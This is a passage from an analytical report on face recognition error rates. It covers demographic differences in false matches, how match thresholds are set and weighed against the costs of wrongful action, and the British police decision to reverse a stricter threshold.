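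That experience was a poor guide to a search of this size. A resemblance found in one of every ten million pairs of prints is almost certain to turn up among tens of millions of people. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the computer had worked as designed by finding the closest prints, including those most likely to confuse an examiner. The prior odds of a true match were also low, since most people who could have touched a bag in Madrid would not have been in an American police database.

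The examiners could have avoided the mistake despite the similarity. They explained away visible differences between the prints, and after seeing Mayfield's print they began to find matching details in blurred parts of the Madrid print. The FBI now requires examiners to finish and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any candidate's.

Ken Smith, an examiner who spent 14 years on a board that investigated fingerprint errors, told the Office of the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications. All but one involved a candidate from a computer search. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many identifications began with a search, but the pattern fits what the formula predicts about large databases.

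## Differences in false match rates between demographic groups

The formula for large databases uses one false match rate for everybody, but most face recognition algorithms falsely match people in some groups far more often than people in others. Researchers call this gap a demographic differential. An agency that knows only an algorithm's average rate can't tell how strong the evidence from a match is against a particular person.

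### From *Gender Shades* to tests of recognition

The best-known early evidence of bias comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were least accurate for women with darker skin. Such programs assign a single photograph to a category and do not identify anyone. Face recognition compares two photographs and produces a similarity score, so poor results in classifying sex do not prove poor results in recognizing faces.

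People still widely cited such findings against face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured recognition itself. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa applications, immigration benefit applications and border crossings. According to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019), which reproduces NIST's announcement, no earlier study had looked at demographic effects in one-to-many search.

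False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On the immigration application photographs, false positive rates were highest among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest among people born in Eastern Europe. On US mugshots, they were highest among American Indians and also high among African Americans and Asians. Rates were higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. There were exceptions, including some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

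Most academic studies did not show these gaps because they held the false positive rate equal for every group, which in effect gives each group its own threshold, and then compared the misses. Grother and colleagues point out that a real system usually applies one threshold to everyone, so the difference appears as extra false positives for some groups.

### The spread among current algorithms

NIST now publishes false positive rates by group for one-to-many algorithms, along with an explanation last updated in December 2025. The gallery holds 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults. The 858,098 probes are higher-quality photographs from application offices, and only some of the people in them are in the gallery. The eight groups are men and women born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST has no detailed data on ethnicity, so it uses country of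 birth as a proxy and chose countries with little recent migration from other continents.

The agency set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of non-mated searches for East European women gave a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. An organization that picks an algorithm for its average accuracy could end up with either algorithm.

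Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the gallery holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gives the software more chances to make a false match. Dividing by the number of people in each group reduces the gap to about 60-fold per comparison. The same correction widens the gap for West African women. NIST also reports a case in which their FPIR was 19 times that of East European women, but the gallery holds fewer than half as many West African women, so the gap per comparison is about 50-fold.

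False match rates vary more widely when groups are defined by age as well as sex and country of birth. In a one-to-one test of an Innovatrics algorithm, at a threshold set for an overall FMR of about 1 in 33,000, two Polish men aged 20 to 35 falsely matched about once in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times the rate for the young Polish men. All the photographs were well-controlled portraits.

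False match rates also differ by sex and age in searches. In slides from 2022, NIST reported that one threshold gave a false match in 0.1% of non-mated searches for men aged 30 to 45 and 0.88% for women of that age. For other ages, the rate ranged from 0.04% in one group of men to 3.05% in one group of women.

Even a low false match rate adds up over a large gallery. If the Innovatrics algorithm compared a young Polish man with 1,000 other young Polish men at the test threshold, about 6% of non-mated searches would give a false match. A search for a Nigerian woman over 65 among 1,000 women like her would give about 14 false matches on average. A sensible operator would use a stricter threshold for searches, but would still have to choose one threshold for both groups.

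### Who is searched and who is in the gallery

To estimate how many false positives each group will get, NIST extends the formula for large databases to several groups. For a person in group *i*, the calculation takes the rate at which that group falsely matches each group *j*, multiplies it by the number of people from group *j* in the gallery, and adds up the results:

FPIR of group *i* ≈ sum over all groups *j* of (FMR between *i* and *j* × gallery entries from *j*)

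false positives in group *i* = non-mated searches for group *i* × FPIR of group *i*

In the agency's own example, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and women and men never falsely match each other:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gallery entries | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| FMR within the group | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| FPIR | 20% | 0.8% |
| False positives in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

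Women make up a fifth of the gallery but have 25 times the FPIR of men. (The exact formula gives women an FPIR of 18% instead of 20%.) Their small number in the gallery keeps their FPIR lower than it would otherwise be. With 50,000 people of each sex, the approximate formula would make it 100 times that of men. The number of false positives also depends on how many searches the operator runs. If the operator searched for 25 men for every woman, both sexes would have the same number of false positives, although each search for a woman would still be 25 times as likely to produce one.

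Setting the false match rate between women and men to zero is a fairly reasonable simplification. In its tests of searches, NIST found that false matches were perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely between two groups than within one. The main exception it mentions is that males and females aged 12 to 20 falsely match each other fairly often. Like the simpler formula, the calculation works only for algorithms that compare the probe with every entry.

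An algorithm with the same FMR within every group can still produce unequal results. Suppose two-thirds of the people walking past a camera are black, two-thirds of the people on the watchlist are black, and false matches happen only between two black people or between two people who aren't black. There are then twice as many black passers-by as others, and each is compared with twice as many watchlist faces from their own group. Black people would therefore get four out of five false alerts, the same proportion as in London in 2024–25. The London result alone can't show whether the algorithm, the watchlist or the choice of location was responsible.

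Fingerprint and iris recognition seem to avoid most of this problem. NIST notes that researchers widely believe the false match rates of both don't depend on demographic group, so adding people from one group to the gallery raises the risk of a false match equally for everybody.

### Tests of the algorithms that British police use

The UK tests used a gallery with about 30,000 police custody photographs from each of six groups, so an unbalanced gallery does not explain the differences in results. The probe images were of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. For the Cognitec algorithm in the Police National Database, the National Physical Laboratory reported the following rates at a threshold of 0.80. The last two columns are calculated from those rates, and the precision figures assume that one in ten people searched for is enrolled.

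| Group | Hit rate | FPIR | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98.7% | 0.04% | about 2,500 | 99.6% |
| Asian | 99.4% | 4.0% | 25 | 73% |
| Black | 99.2% | 5.5% | 18 | 67% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% | about 250 | 96% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% | 10 | 53% |

On these figures, a match for a white person is almost certainly right, while a match for a black woman is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The detective would see the same software and threshold in both cases, and possibly the same score. The rate for white people is a rough estimate, with a standard error as large as the rate itself, but the gap would still be wide if there were several times as many false matches. The FPIR was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

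At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm gave no false matches, but it missed 2.1% of enrolled Asian people, 8.7% of enrolled white people and 13.1% of enrolled black people. Among enrolled black men, it missed 17%.

The Home Office chose an algorithm from Idemia for the service it plans to use for national face searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test on the same photographs. Every true match scored at least 3,981 and no false match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave perfect results for every group. Harder photographs would probably make the scores for true and false matches overlap.

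Idemia's algorithm makes more false matches at lower thresholds, which allows its error rates to be compared between groups. At a setting with an overall FPIR of 2%, the rate was 2.4% for black people and 1.5% for white people. Black women still had the highest rate, at 3.8%, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Cognitec's algorithm had a similar overall rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80, but its rate for black people was more than 100 times its rate for white people.

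The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of the software on recordings of volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in 2022. The watchlist contained 180,000 images, none of which showed the volunteers.

At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, three people triggered all seven false alerts: an Asian man, a black man and a black woman. The laboratory judged the software equitable at this setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but a test with only seven false alerts was unlikely to detect any difference that wasn't very large. At 50 there were 21 false alerts and the differences were significant, with an FPIR of 2.67% for black women and zero for white people.

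Few police forces use a watchlist that long. With 18,000 images, about the length of the Metropolitan Police's list, the laboratory expects a tenth as many false alerts, which gives an FPIR of 0.27% for black women at a threshold of 50. This is still above the limit of 0.1% (1 in 1,000) that the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises in most situations. The laboratory therefore judged the software not equitable at this watchlist size and threshold.

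### Who a false match harms

In live face recognition, a false match mainly harms a passer-by, whom an officer may stop and question. It may also harm the person on the watchlist, because police could record them as having been somewhere they were not.

The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match in a retrospective search harms the person in the gallery whom the software wrongly lists as a candidate, and who may become a suspect. The person in the probe, whom the police have not yet identified, loses nothing if the software names someone else. The wrongly listed person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. When police search for a young black woman who is not in the gallery, the people put at risk are therefore mostly other young black women.

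When an immigration agency searches for applicants using a second name, the applicant bears the risk of a false match, which Grother and colleagues say could lead to false accusation, detention or deportation. They also argue that demographic differences in the algorithm's false positives don't matter in searches without a threshold, because the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whoever is in the probe image. The result then depends on how well the reviewer judges those candidates.

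The UK results mostly support this argument. With equal numbers of searches for the six groups and no threshold, the top-ranked stranger was a black woman in 20% of searches and a white man in 13%, compared with 17% if the shares had been equal. With a threshold of 0.70, black women made up 37% of the top-ranked strangers and white men 4%. But only about a third of searches then returned anyone, so the threshold protected both groups, though it protected white men much more. In 1,000 searches, the number of black women at the top of the list fell from about 200 to 126, and the number of white men from about 130 to 14.

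The National Physical Laboratory then recalculated these shares as if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. White men would be the subject of 69% of searches and make up 29% of the top-ranked strangers at the same threshold. Asian men would be the subject of 7% of searches and make up 27%, and for black women the figures would be 1% and 9%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. That is true of the totals, since black women's share fell from 37% to 9%. It doesn't help a black woman in the gallery when police do search for someone like her. (A real police gallery would also contain far more white men than this one did.)

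Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, note that the three American wrongful arrests linked to face recognition and reported by the summer of 2020 all involved black men, although tests usually find higher false positive rates for women. Search numbers may also help explain this difference. If police search for many more men than women and hold many more men in their galleries, men can suffer most of the wrongful arrests even though each search for a woman is riskier. Three cases are too few to test this explanation.

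### Why false matches vary more than misses

When the 2019 results came out, Patrick Grother said the study had not explored the causes of these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has since offered an explanation. Some algorithms give pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another. This can happen when the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from the first group for it to learn to tell those people apart reliably.

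The best evidence that training data contributes to these gaps comes from algorithms developed in China. Grother and colleagues found that a number of them had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. The developers presumably had plenty of East Asian photographs to train on. Bad photography can't be the main cause, since the gaps appear even with good portraits. Some developers have also reduced the gaps since 2019, so natural variation in faces does not make large gaps unavoidable.

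Training data may not fully explain the differences between groups. In 2019, false match rates were consistently higher for women across algorithms and data sets, and it is not obvious that every developer would have been short of photographs of women. Another reason, according to NIST, is that developers do not train their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. An algorithm can then score well on average while performing badly on groups whose faces are harder for it to tell apart.

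A modest shift in scores can produce a large difference in FPIR between groups. In the Corsight test, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the FPIR. If strangers from one group scored 3.5 points higher than strangers from another, their FPIR would therefore be about twice as high. A shift of 23 points would make it about 100 times as high.

Changing the threshold affects the miss rate much less than the false positive identification rate (FPIR). When the National Physical Laboratory raised the threshold from 45 to 60, the FPIR fell from 1.20% to 0.05%, a factor of 24, while the miss rate rose from about 6% to 13%. Most true matches score far above the threshold, so moving it, or shifting a group's scores by the same amount, affects few of them. False matches come from the highest-scoring strangers, and a small shift can multiply the number who score above the threshold.

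Unlike false matches, which depend on how similar two people look to the algorithm, misses depend on how much two photographs of the same person differ. Dim lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, bright lighting can wash out fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height catches very tall or short people at an angle. In the 2019 study, black and white Americans had the lowest miss rates on mugshots, which police take with standard lighting. On the lower-quality border-crossing photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates than others. Grother and colleagues attribute the change to image quality. A better camera can therefore narrow a gap in miss rates, but it won't stop an algorithm from matching clear photographs of two different people.

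### Measuring a differential

A buyer comparing dozens of algorithms needs a shorter summary than a table of error rates for every group, and choosing a single number has proved difficult. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that bias had fallen as developers worked on it, but that it was hard to say by how much.

Howard and colleagues tested two early proposals for measuring differences between groups, using error rates from 126 algorithms. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses the largest difference in error rates between any two groups. Because false match rates are so small, this can hide a large ratio between them. For example, rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 differ by a factor of 100 but by less than 0.001. The Inequity Rate, from scientists at NIST, divides the highest rate by the lowest.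 It has no upper limit and can't be calculated if any group has no errors, which becomes more likely as the groups get smaller.

A 2024 international standard requires two other measures, which NIST now publishes for each algorithm. The first is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so a result of 1 means that all groups have the same rate. The geometric mean of *n* rates is the *n*th root of their product, and one very high rate distorts it less than it would an ordinary average.

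The second measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It takes the average absolute difference between the groups' error rates and divides it by twice their mean. For *n* groups with error rates *x* and mean rate *x̄*, the version that Howard and colleagues use is:

G = (n ÷ (n − 1)) × (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2n²x̄)

The first factor corrects for the small number of groups. A coefficient of 0 means equal rates, and 1 means that one group has all the errors. Applying both measures to the UK results for men and women of the three ethnicities gives:

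| Algorithm and threshold | Overall FPIR | Lowest and highest group | Worst group ÷ geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 1.6% and 38.5% | 4.5 | 0.57 |
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.0% and 9.9% | not calculable | 0.72 |
| Idemia, 1,860 | 10.0% | 7.5% and 15.6% | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| Idemia, 2,010 | 5.0% | 3.2% and 9.1% | 1.8 | 0.25 |

By both measures, Idemia's algorithm treats the groups far more equally. White men had no false matches in the second row, so the geometric mean is zero. The first measure therefore fails in the same way as the Inequity Rate, but the Gini coefficient still works.

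Neither measure shows which group is worst affected or how often false matches occur. Raising the Cognitec threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 increased the Gini coefficient even though every group had fewer false matches. An algorithm that gave a false match in half of each group's non-mated searches would have a perfect coefficient of zero.

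## Setting the threshold for action

The threshold in a face recognition system is a score, and passing it means only that the system reports a match. Deciding whether to arrest someone requires a different threshold, the probability of a correct match above which acting does less harm, on average, than holding back. People often confuse the two because both may appear as percentages.

### Turning a score into a probability

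Florida police arrested Robert Dillon after software reported a "93% match" between him and a suspect. Such a figure is normally a similarity score, not a 93% chance that he was the suspect.

A score must be calibrated before it can be read as a probability. Testers run searches with known answers, group the results by score and count how many in each group are right. If 93% of the matches labelled 93% are right, the label is calibrated, but it holds only where the base rate is the same as in the test. The likelihood ratio of a score is more useful because it doesn't depend on the base rate. It is the share of searches for enrolled people that produce that score, divided by the share of searches for people who aren't enrolled that produce it.

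The National Physical Laboratory's results for the Cognitec algorithm allow a rough estimate of how likely a match is to be right at different scores. Subtracting the rates at two neighbouring thresholds gives the share of searches whose best score fell between those thresholds. The last two columns show the estimate if one in ten, or half, of the people searched for are enrolled.

| Best score | Enrolled people | Non-mated searches | Likelihood ratio | Right, if 1 in 10 enrolled | Right, if half enrolled |
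|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 91.9% | 0.0% | not calculable | not calculable | not calculable |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.2% | about 28 | 75% | 96% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 | 7% | 39% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 0.05 | 0.5% | 5% |

A match scoring 0.82 passes a threshold of 0.80, yet it is weak evidence that the person is *not* in the gallery, because enrolled people nearly always score higher. As a group, matches at or above 0.80 have a likelihood ratio of about 37, but almost all of that strength comes from the high scores. An officer told only that a face "passed the threshold" can't tell whether its score was high or barely above 0.80.

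The test used good photographs. True matches from blurred security footage score lower, so the same score could be stronger or weaker evidence of a match with such footage. A police force would need to repeat the calculation with images like its own.

### Weighing a wrongful action against a miss

Suppose a match has probability *p* of being right. Acting on a wrong match costs C_FP, and failing to act on a right one costs C_FN, where each cost is the extra harm of the wrong choice over the right one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller, which rearranges to:

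p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), and the computer scientist Charles Elkan set out the rule for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the threshold is 91%.

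In odds, the rule is that the posterior odds must exceed C_FP ÷ C_FN. Dividing that ratio by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence needs:

required likelihood ratio = (C_FP ÷ C_FN) ÷ prior odds

Suppose acting wrongly is 10,000 times worse than missing a target, and the base rate is 1 in 10,000. Action is then justified only if the probability that the identified subject is a target exceeds 99.99%. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 10,000 × 9,999, or just under 100 million. With a hit rate of 90%, this requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 111 million.

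The Metropolitan Police's street deployments in 2024–25 had a false positive rate of about 1 in 300,000, which gives a likelihood ratio of 270,000 if the hit rate was 90%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 27 alarms would be right for each one that was wrong, a precision of 96%. But acting on all 28 would prevent 27 misses and cause one mistake as bad as 10,000 misses.

Errors unrelated to face comparison can also keep a system from meeting such a strict standard. If one gallery record in 1,000 carries the wrong name, even a system that matches every face correctly will give the right name only 99.9% of the time.

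Nobody can measure precisely how bad each kind of mistake is, and people will disagree about it. But the rule also lets us infer from a threshold how the mistakes are being weighed. A police force that arrests people on a 90% probability is treating a wrongful arrest as no worse than nine missed arrests, even if nobody has said so. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Laurence Tribe objected to telling jurors how much risk of convicting an innocent person they should accept, because a trial is also meant to express a refusal to knowingly sacrifice innocent people. I think this objection is weaker for a machine, because someone has to set its threshold as a number anyway.

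### Capping false positives first

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson fixed the highest false positive rate they would accept, then looked for the test that found the most targets within that limit. They proved that the best test flags every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cutoff. The cost rule also leads to a cutoff on the likelihood ratio, but sets it from the costs and the base rate, while Neyman and Pearson's method sets it from the false positive limit alone.

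The College of Policing advises a limit of 0.1% on false alerts. Setting such a cap doesn't require estimating how many wanted people are in the crowd or how much harm a wrongful stop does. The cap also gives innocent people the same average protection wherever they walk.

The College's limit doesn't make alerts reliable, though. For the 4.65 million faces that the Metropolitan Police scanned in 2026, it would have allowed 4,650 false alerts, whereas the force actually had 17. With 4,650 false alerts, the force's 2,860 or so correct ones would have made up only 38% of all alerts. The policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), told Parliament in the written answer *Police* that the Home Office had not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications.

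Some forces mix the two approaches. According to PoliticsHome, Suffolk Police normally keep their threshold at 0.55 or above but say they might justify a lower one when looking for suspects just after a terrorist attack. The cost rule supports this if officers respond to an alert by talking to the person, because missing a suspect could lead to deaths and the suspects are more likely than usual to be nearby. It wouldn't support shooting someone based on the same alert.

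Some people might say that killing an innocent person is an infinite harm. As C_FP grows toward infinity, the required probability approaches 100%, which no real evidence can reach, so the rule becomes a ban on acting. That ban may be defensible, but an infinite cost would also forbid any other action with a tiny chance of killing someone innocent, such as driving a police car to an emergency. If a miss could also kill an innocent person, both costs are infinite and the formula gives no answer. It makes more sense either to use a very large finite cost or to ban a particular use outright and defend the ban on other grounds.

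### When it pays to wait

The cost rule assumes a choice between acting and not acting, but an officer can often make inquiries first. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this kind of choice using the example of whether to develop a natural area now or wait. Development can't be undone, so waiting keeps both options open. Arrow and Fisher showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back from the irreversible option, even for a decision maker who doesn't mind risk.

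The same reasoning applies to an arrest that would put someone in jail for months. In this example, jailing the wrong person counts as 100 units of harm and letting the right one escape counts as 50. A day of checking will reveal the truth, but a guilty suspect has a 5% chance of escaping in the meantime.

```
The match is 90% likely to be right
|
|-- Arrest now                               expected cost 10
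|     |-- right person (90%)                 cost 0
|     `-- wrong person (10%)                 cost 100
|
|-- Drop the case                            expected cost 45
|     |-- right person (90%)                 cost 50
|     `-- wrong person (10%)                 cost 0
|
`-- Check for a day, then decide             expected cost 2.25
      |-- right person, arrested (85.5%)     cost 0
      |-- right person, escaped (4.5%)       cost 50
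      `-- wrong person, cleared (10%)        cost 0
```

Under the cost rule, the threshold is 100 ÷ 150, or 67%. A 90% probability therefore justifies an arrest if the only alternative is to drop the case, but checking first is still more than four times better.

Now suppose the suspect may be holding a kidnapped child, and that if he is the right man, a day's delay brings a 5% chance that the child dies, at a cost of 1,000. Waiting then has an expected cost of 45 while an immediate arrest still costs 10. Delay is now the choice more likely to do irreversible harm. With checks that always reveal the truth, waiting is better only when:

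p × chance of a loss during the delay × cost of that loss < (1 − p) × C_FP

Police can sometimes change these numbers, for example by watching the suspect while they check his alibi. Waiting has no value unless someone uses the time to investigate.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, gives a rule for when to stop checking. The investigator multiplies the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence as they come in, acts if the product passes an upper limit, drops the case if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise keeps gathering evidence. For a false positive rate α and a miss rate β, the limits are roughly (1 − β) ÷ α and β ÷ (1 − α). An α of 1 in a million and a β of 10% give limits of about 900,000 and 0.1.

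In the example that needs a likelihood ratio of 100 million, a face match with a ratio of 270,000 would have to be combined with independent evidence that has a ratio of about 370. Running a second algorithm on the same blurred photograph adds little, because the same lookalike may produce a false match in both.

### Requiring thirty matches

In 2021, Apple announced a plan to build up evidence in this way by comparing photographs that people uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) set an initial threshold of about 30 matching images before a human reviewer could see anything. Apple aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion.

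Requiring 30 matches before acting can make a modest test very strict. Suppose one innocent photograph in a million matches by chance. If the errors are independent, an account with a million innocent photographs has a 63% chance of at least one false match, but only about a 1 in 10^33 chance of 30 or more. However, the system also misses anyone with fewer than 30 known images.

Here too, the weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. Someone may take dozens of nearly identical photographs of one scene, and if one is falsely matched, the others may be too. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had also made unrelated images with matching fingerprints. Apple planned a second, different fingerprint check on its servers to guard against such tricks, but it abandoned the plan in December 2022 after objections mostly about surveillance rather than error rates. In face recognition,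 30 stills from one video would be a poor substitute for 30 independent matches, because they all show the same face, which may resemble someone else's.

### When an alarm leads only to another test

Breast cancer screening can use a far lower threshold. In *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

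In earlier results from the trial, only about 30% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer. That precision would be too low to justify jailing people, but a recalled woman gets more scans and perhaps a biopsy, and surgeons don't operate because of the software's score. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, then under the cost rule anyone whose probability of cancer is above 2% should be recalled. The threshold can't be zero, because recalls cause anxiety and some needless biopsies.

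### The British police reversal

British police similarly defend a low threshold in retrospective searches on the grounds that a match only starts an inquiry. In 2024 they raised the threshold on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, and then reversed the decision.

Drawing on police documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that in September 2024 the National Physical Laboratory's early results alerted police chiefs to the Cognitec algorithm's bias. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

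Home Office minister Hanson (2025) told Parliament in an answer titled *Biometrics* that ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024. The public learned of it in December 2025, when the government published the test. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard only the week before. It called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

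In the documents, police acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. At that rate, the higher threshold would have left about 10,500 more searches a month with nothing to follow up. Some of those might have identified a violent offender. The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer must both examine every potential match, and that officers must find other evidence before they act.

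Critics doubted that these reasons were good enough. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that wrong matches also waste police time. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But Preston, Lowe and colleagues, speaking for the elected commissioners who oversee the police, said in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

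The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many correct matches were lost by raising the threshold, because it includes both true and false matches. If police photographs were as good as the test photographs, a threshold of 0.90 would still have found 92% of enrolled people. In that case, at most about 15% of the people searched for were enrolled, and nearly all the lost matches were wrong. But if the photographs were so poor that the hit rate fell from 90% to 30%, nearly half of the people searched for could have been enrolled, and about two-thirds of the lost matches would then have been correct.

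Results from Scotland fit the first explanation better. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that Police Scotland searched the database 3,813 times in 2023–24 and got 57 positive matches or leads, a rate of 1.5%. Scottish searches may not be typical, but forces could settle the question by rerunning old searches from solved cases at both thresholds. Neither the police nor the Home Office has published such a test.

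They have also refused to say what the threshold is now. The Home Office says the setting the police use finds over 99% of enrolled people. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the hit rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4% at 0.85, so the setting is probably no higher than about 0.80. At 0.80, nearly one in ten searches for black women who were not in the test database gave a false match, and the real database is about 100 times as large.

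I think a low threshold is reasonable for deciding which faces a trained reviewer looks at, provided that officers apply a much higher standard before they arrest anyone. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a police inspectorate report from November 2026, which found that some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, and that others made too few checks before acting. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury and took him into custody although he offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in another city. While officers fall short of the higher standard, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest as well as waste a reviewer's time, so the case for the low threshold is much weaker.

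The government's main response is to replace the algorithm with one from Idemia. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to use the new algorithm only at the settings where tests had found no significant bias. Jones told Parliament that month that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises legislation and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

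### One strict threshold or several

The police council's short-lived change protected the worst-affected groups by making the threshold stricter for everyone. Another way is to give each group its own threshold. To compare the two using the Cognitec results, suppose that no group's FPIR may exceed 2% and that only the five tested thresholds are available. Black women and Asian people of both sexes then need a threshold of 0.85. The middle columns show the results of applying 0.85 to everyone, and the right-hand columns show the results of giving each group the lowest threshold that meets the limit.

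| Group | Hit rate at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.85 | Own threshold | Hit rate | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 98.0% | 1.2% | 0.85 | 98.0% | 1.2% |
| Asian women | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.85 | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.85 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Black men | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.80 | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| White women | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.80 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White men | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 | 99.3% | 1.6% |

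On good photographs, a single strict threshold lowers the hit rate only slightly, by at most 3.6 percentage points for any group. Separate thresholds for each group recover those hits but expose white men to false matches that the strict threshold prevents.

Separate thresholds are also hard to apply. NIST notes that a system usually cannot reconfigure itself according to who is in the probe. Software could guess the person's sex and ethnicity, but this would add errors. The system could instead use the recorded details of the person in the gallery, who is usually from the same group. But a rule that openly sets a different standard of evidence by race could count as direct discrimination under British equality law, even if its purpose is to equalise errors.

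The cost rule gives some support to separate thresholds. If a wrongful arrest is equally bad for everyone, police should require the same probability that a match is right, whoever the person is, and the score that corresponds to that probability differs between groups. Equal false positive rates don't guarantee equal probabilities. With a hit rate of 98% and an FPIR of 1%, a match is 92% likely to be right if one in ten of the people searched for in a group are enrolled, but only 50% likely if one in 100 are. To equalise the probability, an agency would have to set a stricter threshold for the group with the smaller share enrolled. It would also have to know how many of the people it searches for are enrolled, which police forces generally don't know.

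## How much testing it takes to show that errors are rare

An agency that sets a strict standard for action still has to show that its system meets that standard. The earlier examples required false positive rates of 1 in 11 million and 1 in 111 million. A test of a few thousand searches can't show that a system's rate is that low, even if the system makes no mistakes.

### What a clean result proves

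Suppose testers run *n* non-mated searches and get no false matches. If the searches are independent and the true FPIR is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when *p* is small. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate to be the one at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3 ÷ n

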